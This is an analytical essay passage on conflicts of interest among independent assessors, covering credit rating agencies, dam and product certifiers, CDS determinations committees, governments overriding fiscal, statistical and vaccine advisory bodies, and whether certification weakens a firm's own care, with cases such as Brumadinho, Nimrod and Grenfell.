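Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The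 rise occurred only among bonds that would bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. The higher ratings saved issuers an average of about $51,000 a year in interest on each bond.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable interpretation of the same period. A company may share private information with an agency it hires. Ratings paid for by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default than those paid for by investors, so some of the apparent optimism may have reflected such information.

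Both findings can be true, because ratings that are always slightly too high may still track credit quality better than ratings that are right on average but erratic. The consistently high ratings are better for an investor who wants to know which of two bonds is safer, but worse for a pension fund that must sell bonds rated below a fixed level, because the trigger fires too late.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings got worse as competition increased, although politicians have often hoped for the opposite. The paper studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch gained more share, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became less informative about bond prices. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting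 default. In one version of the analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduces the future profits that an agency protects by being accurate. In the dam example, if rivals halve the $5 million of future work that an engineer stands to lose, shading the assessment is profitable up to an 8% chance of being caught, instead of 4%. Issuers shopping for the highest rating is a less likely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch rated. The finding is disputed. In 2015, Bae, Kang and Wang dealt differently with unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

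More direct evidence of catering comes from a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

### Taking the choice away from the client

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market in which issuers can shop for ratings and some investors take ratings at face value. Two agencies can then serve investors worse than one, because the second gives the issuer another rating to choose from. The proposed remedy is to make issuers pay before they learn the rating and to require publication of every rating an agency produces. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to the first measure, charging upfront.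 An agency that does so is paid even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to go further, passing an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have set up a board to assign a credit rating agency to each new complex security, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea first. The SEC reported in December 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and did not set up the board.

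Assigning assessors by lot has drawbacks. An agency that gets its work this way has less reason to do it well, unless someone measures its accuracy and pays or selects it accordingly. Measuring the accuracy of bond ratings means waiting years for defaults. A new assessor also has to learn the client's business, and Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may suit complicated cases such as company accounts. Agencies that want to be in the lottery will also lobby whoever runs it.

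These costs look manageable for dams. The licensing office could charge all owners a fee, choose engineers at random from a qualified list and send a second engineer to one dam in five. Even if the second engineer noticed only half of the shaded estimates, an engineer who shaded one would have a 10% chance of being caught, well above the 4% at which shading stops being worthwhile. The second engineer would need the same access to the gauges and would have to come from outside the firms that compete for the original work.

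### When investors pay instead

Going back to charging investors would remove the issuer's influence, but investors have money at stake too. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, for saying in its application for official recognition that it didn't know whether its subscribers would gain or lose if particular securities fell. Its staff did know this about some clients, and on at least three occasions the information reached the agency's founder, who was also its main analyst.

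CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment on whether knowing a client's financial position biases ratings. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and rated two companies using a standard model's output. They gave a company higher ratings if they had learned that an important client owned its securities, and lower ratings if the client was betting against it. The bias shrank when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice. Students are a weak substitute for analysts with careers to protect. Investors' interests also probably cancel out in part, since some subscribers want a high rating and others a low one, whereas nearly every issuer wants a high one.

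The harder problem is that people can use a rating without paying for it. If a rating costs $200,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 100 investors, it is worth producing. But each investor would rather let the others subscribe and get the result from them. An agency could keep its ratings secret from non-subscribers, but then regulators and pension funds could hardly use them as a public trigger in their rules.

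The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that having issuers pay for ratings gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the possible conflict of interest. It points out that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often even in the mortgage crisis of 2008–2009. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that each rating indicated the level of risk it was supposed to. Skreta and Veldkamp note that complex debt securities defaulted much more often than corporate bonds with identical ratings.

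### The certified dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had certified the dam as stable in 2018. Vale chose and paid the certifier, and needed the certificate to satisfy Brazilian regulations.

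Emails that investigators obtained suggest commercial pressure. In May 2018 an engineer at TÜV SÜD warned colleagues that the dam might not pass, and predicted that Vale would, as usual, push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign anyway. They signed, although their calculations gave a safety factor of 1.09 against one kind of failure, meaning that the dam was about 9% stronger than the load on it. Experts advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3. Prosecutors also say that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam that year, which would mean that Vale shopped for the certificate and TÜV SÜD accommodated it.

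Readers of a certificate marked only "stable" can't tell how close the decision was. If the law had required TÜV SÜD to publish the safety factor of 1.09 and the standard it applied, other engineers could have objected in time to move people out of the way.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility, and Vale says it relied on the experts it hired. In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. A dispute over jurisdiction delayed the case, which restarted in the federal courts in 2023. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. The town and relatives of the victims had also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais in reparations, and in 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors about the safety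 of its dams. A settlement doesn't establish what happened between Vale and its certifier, so the emails are strong evidence of pressure but not yet of a crime.

### Traders who rule on their own contracts

Some deciders have a financial interest of their own, independent of any client. A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Since 2009, regional committees of banks and investment firms have decided for the whole market whether a default or similar "credit event" has occurred. Their members trade these swaps, so they can gain or lose money on a single finding.

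ISDA, the trade association for this market, argues that the rules keep the conflict of interest under control. Each committee has seats for ten dealers (mostly large banks) and five investment firms. Finding a credit event takes 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, so the dealers can't declare one without the votes of at least two investors. Members may use only public information, and ISDA publishes each member's vote. If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to a panel of outside experts.

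The committees are smaller in practice. Randy Priem, who works for the Belgian financial regulator but writes in a personal capacity, counts nine dealers and three other firms. If the 80% threshold applies to filled seats, a finding requires ten of the twelve votes, so nine dealers who agree need only one more.

Awrey (2013), in *Hardwired Conflicts*, compares the committee members to referees who may bet on the matches they referee. The 14 largest dealers were party to contracts covering about 90% of the market in 2010. An unhappy trader can't easily move to a competing system, because the standard contract is useful because everyone else uses it. Awrey sees a parallel with Libor, a benchmark interest rate that several of the same banks manipulated. He doesn't claim that committee members have abused their position, but says public information would be unlikely to reveal it if they had.

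ISDA replies that dealers are not always on the same side. A bank that sells swaps to its clients may also buy them to protect its own loans. In almost six years and well over 1,000 questions, the committees failed to reach an 80% majority only twice, and both times dealers and investors voted on each side.

This record is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the questions were easy, such as whether a company had filed for bankruptcy, and agreement on those is little evidence of how members vote on hard ones. In the first of the two divided cases, in 2009, the outside panel decided against the majority of the committee. One reversal doesn't prove bias, since impartial members can also disagree about a hard case. A mixture of dealers and investors on each side doesn't rule out bias either, because a bank and a hedge fund can hold the same position. After the Italian directories company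 Seat Pagine Gialle missed a payment, some traders claimed that several members had voted according to what they stood to gain.

Outsiders can see how a member voted but not what it had at stake, so they cannot check such a claim. Priem proposes that members disclose their financial interest in the borrower, and that the people who decide how to vote no longer be allowed to know their firm's position. Disclosure could be informative even in a single case. If each member voted independently and was as likely to vote against its position as with it, the chance that 12 or more of 15 votes would match the members' positions would be only about 2%. Priem also considers barring members with a conflict from voting, but this would exclude most of the large dealers and much of the expertise.

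Reform has been slow. In 2016 ISDA's members picked an outside company to take over as the committees' secretary, but the change needed the votes of 12 of the 15 members and never happened. A 2024 review by the law firm Linklaters recommended that the committees add up to three independent members, one as chair, let a simple majority send a question to an independent panel, and publish adequate reasons for important decisions. According to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review of the functioning of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a consultation of 50 market participants found broad support for many of the changes.

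Simon Firth, who led the review, complained that the committee "marks its own homework" because it also wrote its own rules. IFR's *CDS panel set to add independent committee* (2025) reports his suggestion that retired judges and lawyers could oversee it. In July 2025 the committees voted to hand the rules over to a new governance committee, which may not take part in their decisions. But ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) shows that the new committee's members also come from the industry: ten dealers, five investors, two clearing houses and the data company S&P Global. Independent members and a duty to publish reasons were still planned at that point.

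Expertise and open votes are probably enough when the question is whether a company missed a payment, because any trader can check the answer and a wrong vote would embarrass the firm that cast it. They are not enough when the contract's wording leaves room for judgement, because a member can then vote for its own profit and give a respectable legal reason or none. The outside panel is the better safeguard in those cases, and two referrals in almost six years would be a small burden for a market this size. But a question reaches the panel only if the members disagree, and they may not disagree if 12 of them would profit from the same answer.

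## Governments that ignore, rewrite or replace an independent finding

A bank that loses a committee vote on a credit default swap has to pay, because it signed a contract that makes the committee's finding binding. A government that dislikes a finding can ignore it, change the rule behind it, or close, avoid or replace the body that would make the next one. An override is any act by which people in power escape the consequences of a finding. Some overrides have done the government no harm, but at least one contributed to the fall of a prime minister.

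### Ignoring the Medicare warning

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Payroll taxes and premiums pay for part of it, and the general budget pays for much of the rest. A 2003 law requires Medicare's trustees to check each year whether it relies too heavily on the general budget. Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) explains the test, which uses the ratio

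(total spending − dedicated revenue) / total spending.

If Medicare's trustees expect dedicated revenues to leave more than 45% of the program's spending uncovered in the current fiscal year or any of the next six, they must make a formal finding. Findings in two consecutive years count as a "funding warning". The President must then propose legislation within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and Congress must consider a bill under a fast-track procedure. Congress doesn't have to pass anything, and no cuts follow automatically.

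The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013. They resumed in 2018, and the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) contains the ninth in a row. These sixteen warnings have led to one presidential proposal, which George W. Bush sent to Congress in February 2008, and no law. The House of Representatives switched off its fast-track procedure that July and again for 2009 and 2010. Bush had objected from the start that Congress couldn't tell a President what to propose, and the Obama administration treated the duty as advisory. The Congressional Research Service doubts this reading of the Constitution, but no President has faced any consequences for disobeying.

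Medicare's trustees are not an independent body. Serving officials, including the Treasury and health secretaries, hold four of the six seats, and the two seats for public representatives have been empty since July 2015. The warning is mainly a test of what a published finding can achieve. The trustees may also find it easy to be frank because the finding is harmless, whereas under the deficit law of the 1980s an honest forecast could force cuts on the forecaster's own President.

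Presidents also had a respectable reason to ignore this trigger, because it measures the wrong thing. In a Congressional Research Service example using 2012 figures, Medicare spending was $585.0 billion and dedicated revenue was $289.3 billion, which left 50.5% of spending uncovered. Raising payroll taxes by $32.5 billion would have lowered that share to 45% without saving the general budget any money, because payroll taxes pay for hospital care and the general budget pays mostly for doctors and drugs. Reaching 45% by cutting payments for doctors' services would have required $108.2 billion in cuts. *Medicare Finances* (2026), from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, argues that the real problem is Medicare's total cost, which the trigger doesn't measure.

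### Rewriting Europe's deficit rules

Members of the European Union promise to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from national governments, monitors their deficits. In 2003 it could only recommend action against a country, and the finance ministers decided by a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. The country concerned couldn't vote on its own case but could still vote on other countries' cases.

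In 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. The European Commission recommended that finance ministers find the two countries' efforts to reduce their deficits inadequate and give them formal notice, the stage before fines. On 25 November the recommendations failed to get the required majority. The ministers instead suspended both procedures and accepted promises from France and Germany that their deficits would be below 3% in 2005. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the deal.

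The Commission took the ministers to the Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court ruled that they could decline to adopt a recommendation, but could not suspend the procedure in a way the rules didn't provide for or write new demands without a new recommendation from the Commission. The ruling changed little in practice. The Commission accepted 2005 as the deadline, Germany missed that too, and neither country paid a fine. In 2005 the governments rewrote the rules to allow longer deadlines and take more circumstances into account.

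During the euro debt crisis, a 2011 reform reversed the voting rule for deficit fines, so that a fine the European Commission recommended would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. But the Commission could recommend a lower amount, and the ministers accepted its recommendation of zero.

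The reform had made it harder for ministers to overrule the Commission, which gave governments more reason to pressure the Commission itself. Two months earlier its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had explained its patience with France's deficit by saying "because it is France". Leniency in 2016 may have done no harm, since Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP that year and Spain's fell below 3% in 2018. The EU had been stricter about false figures, fining Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending.

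### Leaving a board empty, or taking away its staff

Congress designed the Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2010 to be hard to ignore. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would forecast how fast spending per patient would grow. If the forecast exceeded a target, the board's 15 members had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. The President could dismiss members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the board proposed nothing, the health secretary had to propose the savings instead, so leaving the seats empty wouldn't prevent the cuts.

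President Obama never nominated anyone to the Independent Payment Advisory Board. Opponents claimed it would ration care, although the law prohibited that, and doctors and drug companies feared lower payments. Medicare spending grew slowly in these years, and Medicare's actuary never found that it would exceed the target, so leaving the board empty cost the government nothing. Congress abolished the board in February 2018 with votes from both parties. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that this would cost $17.5 billion in lost savings over ten years.

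Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in 2008, during the financial crisis, to check budget forecasts and estimate the cost of new laws, and gave its three members nine-year terms. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. After the council criticised the new government's budget plans, parliament cut the council's funding almost to zero for 2011, and its analysts lost their jobs.

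Hungary replaced its fiscal council with a new one made up of a chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the state audit office. The first chair had been finance minister in an earlier Orbán government, and the head of the audit office had been a member of parliament for Orbán's party. The constitution of 2012 gave the new council a veto over the budget while public debt is above half of GDP, a power the old council never had. But the new council had hardly any staff to do the kind of calculations that had let the old one contradict the government. A researcher who scored only legal powers might miss this loss and conclude that Hungary had strengthened the council.

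### A budget without a forecast

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts of growth and borrowing. In September 2022 it offered the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, an updated forecast to accompany his plans, but he didn't take up the offer. On 23 September he announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, funded by borrowing. This was legal because the OBR had to produce two forecasts a year, but not one for every budget.

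The pound fell to its lowest ever value against the dollar within three days. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point in less than a week, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop their price from falling. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor reversed almost all of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October.

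The missing forecast was only part of the reason bond prices fell. Investors were also reacting to the tax cuts, and an honest forecast would have confirmed how much more the government had to borrow. Many pension funds had made investments that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Still, without a forecast, investors had to guess the size of the budget gap and had reason to suspect the government didn't want them to know it.

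The Labour government elected in 2024 passed the Budget Responsibility Act that September. The Office for Budget Responsibility must now assess any package of lasting tax or spending measures that costs at least 1% of GDP in a year, whether or not the chancellor asks, but the Act doesn't stop a chancellor from ignoring a bad forecast.

### Dismissing the head of the statistics office

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures employment and prices, and several automatic rules depend on its figures, including the yearly increase in Social Security pensions. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000, according to Newsday (2026). President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. The Senate had confirmed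 her by 86 votes to 8 in 2024, and Fortune (2025) lists the future vice president, JD Vance, among her supporters.

The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before publication. She would therefore have struggled to do what he accused her of, and replacing her was a poor way to change the figures.

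The bureau has continued to publish bad news. Mutikani (2026) found no evidence of manipulation and noted that the bureau reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, as the new commissioner, but the White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist, by 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

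There is more doubt about the bureau's ability to measure the economy than about its honesty. At the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant, and a lack of resources had forced it to collect fewer prices for the inflation index. Mutikani attributes these problems to years of low funding under both parties and to the mass departures of federal workers in 2025, so they would probably have occurred without the dismissal. A plan to remove job protection from about 50,000 federal employees could matter more, because if it covers the statisticians who produce the estimates, a President could dismiss the people who actually control the figures.

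### Replacing the vaccine committee

Unlike the labour statistics chief, members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices make the findings themselves, by voting. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Several federal laws tie insurance cover and public vaccine programmes to its recommendations, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026), a Your Local Epidemiologist commentary that supports the committee's former role.

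In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee and appointed others. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", in effect accusing it of capture. Its members had published detailed declarations of their interests (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). To support his accusation, Kennedy would have had to show which recommendations had favoured manufacturers at patients' expense.

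The new committee weakened the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccine in newborns and for Covid-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children without a vote by the committee, whose members Kennedy had appointed. The government argued in court that the committee was "purely advisory", so the secretary could act without it.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued, and on 16 March federal judge Brian Murphy temporarily suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the January changes. The law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and he found that at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). At a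 hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

The ruling undid the changes but left the country without a working committee. The committee has not met since December 2025, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* (2026). *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026), a commentary critical of the ruling, reports that three meetings were cancelled, that the CDC asked for new nominations on 30 October, and that it has scheduled the next meeting for February 2027.

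Patients bear some of the cost of this delay. International Business Times' *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because the committee had not yet recommended it. Insurers may cover such a vaccine voluntarily, but if the committee recommends it in 2027, many private plans may not have to cover it until January 2029.

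Malone and Malone (2026), in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, defend the replacement by pointing out that the Biden administration replaced the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument because he is one of Kennedy's appointees, but the precedent does suggest that a new government is allowed to replace its advisers. It doesn't answer Murphy's objection that most of the new members lacked the expertise the committee needs.

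### When overriding is right

A written trigger reflects the costs that its authors had in mind. Suppose a severe drought adds $80 million to the value of the water behind the dam. The cost of a false alarm rises from 20 million to 100 million. The cost of a miss stays at 100 million, because a collapse would lose the extra water too. The threshold for lowering the reservoir is now

100 / (100 + 100) = 50%,

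instead of 16.7%. If the chance of failure is 30%, an agency that follows the permit has to drain the town's drinking water, and a governor who stops it is right. The agency has made no mistake about the wall. The permit's authors just didn't think of a drought.

France and Germany could make a similar argument in 2003. Germany's economy was shrinking slightly, and quick budget cuts might have made the slump worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the deficit rules "stupid" a year earlier because they were rigid.

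Elected politicians can also claim a right to override a finding that depends on values. They are entitled to decide how much tax money should go to Medicare, and voters in 2026 have no special reason to accept a 45% limit that Congress chose in 2003. This argument supports repealing or amending the limit, which would make legislators publicly responsible for the choice, but not leaving the law in place and disobeying it every year.

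Overrides weaken the trigger's effect on behaviour, but occasional ones do little harm. The dam owner in the earlier example could spend 5 million on drains or neglect them and lose 20 million of water when the trigger fired. If v is the chance that the governor will override the finding, neglect costs the owner (1 − v) × 20 million on average. Repair is cheaper as long as v is below 75%. If the governor steps in only during a drought, one year in ten, the expected loss is 18 million and the owner still repairs the drains. If the owner expects an override in four cases out of five, the expected loss is 4 million, which is less than the cost of repair, so the owner neglects them.

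### Escape clauses

An escape clause states in advance who may suspend a rule, for what reason and for how long. It is meant to allow rare overrides without letting them become routine.

| Rule | Who can suspend it | Reason required | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare fast-track procedure in the House | A majority of the House | None | Until the House votes to restore it or a new Congress begins |
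| EU deficit rules, as used in 2020 | The Commission and ministers | Severe economic downturn | No fixed limit |
| EU deficit rules since 2024 | Ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | Severe economic downturn | One year, renewable |
| Germany's constitutional borrowing limit | A majority of all members of parliament | Natural disaster or emergency beyond the state's control | Year by year, with a repayment plan |
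| UK duty to have large measures assessed | The Treasury | Emergency | Only for measures meant to last two years or less |

An end date matters when governments suspend a rule, because they are rarely quick to restore limits on themselves. The EU suspended its deficit rules in March 2020 because of the pandemic and restored them only at the end of 2023. The European economy had regained its pre-pandemic size by late 2021, although the war in Ukraine then brought a second shock. Under the 2024 version of the rules, ministers would have to justify a suspension again each year.

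A stated reason matters because a court can compare it with what the government did. During the pandemic, Germany's parliament declared an emergency and authorised extra borrowing. The government moved an unused €60 billion of this into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled the transfer, partly because the government had not adequately explained its connection with the pandemic. The government had to rewrite its budget, and disputes over money helped break up the coalition a year later.

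*Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* (Romanik, 2026) proposes a similar duty for American health secretaries. A secretary who departed from the vaccine committee's advice would have to explain why in public, separating the scientific evidence from considerations such as cost. The proposal would also protect committee members from dismissal without cause. A duty to explain is easier to defend than protection from dismissal because it leaves the elected government in charge.

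For the dam, the permit could let the governor suspend for 30 days any order to lower the water, if the governor publishes the agency's estimate and the reason for waiting. The order would take effect on the 31st day unless the legislature voted to extend the suspension. This suits a drought or a disputed reading, but 30 days is far too long if the wall is deteriorating by the hour. The permit should therefore also set a probability of failure above which nobody can suspend the order.

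### What makes an override expensive

The fastest penalty by far was the one markets imposed on the British government, which needed to sell bonds to the same investors it had left uncertain. Ignoring a Medicare warning has no comparable effect, because the trustees publish their figures anyway and investors have no reason to be surprised. Residents below a dam can't put similar pressure on a governor, since all they could sell is their houses.

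Courts take longer, and they are better at enforcing procedures than at enforcing decisions. The Court of Justice annulled the ministers' improvised suspension in 2004 but couldn't make them vote for enforcement. Judge Murphy suspended Kennedy's appointees but didn't restore the dismissed experts. A court is most useful where the law sets out how a government must appoint or overrule a decider, because a judge can check whether the government followed those rules without expertise in vaccines or dams.

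Little evidence suggests that voters punish governments simply for overriding independent findings. Hungarian voters gave Orbán another two-thirds majority in 2014, after he had dismantled the Fiscal Council, and American voters are more likely to notice a cut in Medicare than an ignored warning about it. The Conservatives lost the British election of 2024 heavily, but turmoil in the bond market had forced Truss out long before then, and the party had many other troubles by the time of the vote.

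When a finding has an automatic consequence, politicians who oppose that consequence have to act to stop it. They can ignore a Medicare warning by doing nothing, but if the payment board's trigger had fired, cuts would have taken effect unless Congress voted for other savings. An automatic consequence therefore makes an override more visible and harder, but it also gives politicians a strong reason to abolish the trigger before it fires. Congress repealed the payment board after eight years, while the Medicare warning, which has never forced anyone to act, has been law since 2003.

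## Does outside certification weaken a firm's own care?

A certifier's finding can do harm even when everyone respects it, because the firm may become less careful. Once an outside engineer has certified that a dam is sound, the technician who walks the crest may look less carefully for cracks, and her manager may come to see her job as renewing the certificate. Critics of certification claim that this loss of care can leave a firm less safe than it would be without a certifier.

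If outside certification makes an owner less careful, its overall effect on safety depends on how good the outside check is. Suppose the owner, working alone, overlooks 20% of serious faults, and an engineer who examines the wall finds half of those. Together they overlook 10%. The engineer's visits would make the town less safe only if the owner began to overlook more than 40%. But if the engineer only reads the owner's paperwork and finds a tenth of the overlooked faults, the town is less safe once the owner overlooks more than 22.2%. A superficial check can therefore do harm even if it makes people only slightly less careful.

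### Why people might take less care

The simplest explanation is that people leave a problem to someone else. At a dam, for example, the technician and the engineer may each rely on the other to catch a crack. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can happen among honest people who care about the dam.

A firm may also put its effort into whatever the certifier examines. If a dam's certificate depends on seepage records, its owner may keep perfect records and neglect the spillway gates. Belot and Schröder (2016) hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of them, but only for mistakes. Checking improved the work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, and it made the students less punctual whatever the penalty.

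Finally, some people are careful because they take pride in their work or feel trusted, and control may weaken that motive. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this with a game. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received twice that amount. Beforehand, the principal could demand a minimum or leave the choice to the agent. When the minimum was 10, agents gave an average of 17.5 points to principals who demanded it and 23 to those who did not.

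Later experiments only partly confirmed this. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the game four times. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss usually did not outweigh the benefit of the enforced minimum.

A certifier is also more like a neutral third party than a boss. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) let such a third party, who earned $5 whatever happened, decide whether to impose the minimum. Far fewer agents responded to control by giving less than when the principal decided, and control was by far more profitable for the principal. The researchers think agents reward a principal who could have controlled them and chose not to. If the law requires every dam to have a certificate, the dam's owner has no such act of trust to reward.

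Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, studied something closer to a real job. They paid online workers $1 to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, and told some of them that they would lose the money if they declared more than eight pictures unreadable. Output fell by 5.5% on average and by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures, but did not change significantly on the easiest third. The loss was concentrated among workers who had put in more time before the rule. This is worrying for a dam, where recognising an unfamiliar fault is among the hardest tasks. But the researchers deliberately chose a rule that workers could easily evade by calling a picture readable and typing in nonsense, so the result applies more to superficial audits than to thorough ones.

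Lost motivation is probably the weakest of these explanations when applied to certification, because the effect shrinks when an outsider imposes the control. An engineer who knows people who live below the dam also has stronger reasons to be careful than a student giving away points.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe that designers had added decades earlier.

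British rules had required military aircraft to have a "safety case" since 2002, a document that identifies the dangers and shows how the operator will control them. For the RAF's Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the document, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

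BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and hid how many were open from its customer. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

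This looks like diffusion of responsibility, since each organisation could believe that another had done the checking. But people already believed the Nimrod was safe before it had the certificate, because it had flown for 30 years, and nobody had removed the danger during the decades when no safety case was required. The ministry was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, which distracted it from safety. So without the safety case, there probably wouldn't have been a careful search either. The safety case was the best opportunity for one, but that opportunity was wasted, and people were then reassured that the search had been done.

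### Certificates at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with newly fitted combustible cladding and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor had each assumed that somebody else was responsible for fire safety. A fire consultant had written that the work would not make it easier for fire to spread up the outside, subject to confirmation in a later version of its report, which it never produced.

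The cladding panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products. The certificate suggested that the panels met Class 0, a standard for how a material's surface burns, but their plastic core was highly combustible. Their manufacturer, Arconic, concealed from the certifier test results showing that the panels burned much worse when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then did not mention the boards in its marketing.

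Grenfell is better evidence than the Nimrod that certificates can discourage people from checking, because the designers had a document that seemed to make checking unnecessary. But the inquiry also found the designers incompetent and unfamiliar with the building regulations, so they might have chosen the same panels without a certificate. Some of the harm also came from deception by the manufacturers, which would have misled a careful reader too.

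### Food plants rated "superior"

In 2008 an auditor rated a Georgia plant owned by the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". The company had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. Salmonella in its products then made more than 700 people ill, and nine died. Its managers had knowingly shipped contaminated food, and its chief executive received a 28-year prison sentence in 2015.

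The company's managers already knew about the contamination, so the audit can hardly have weakened their own care. But it did make customers less careful. Kellogg relied on the company's audit reports, whereas Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it.

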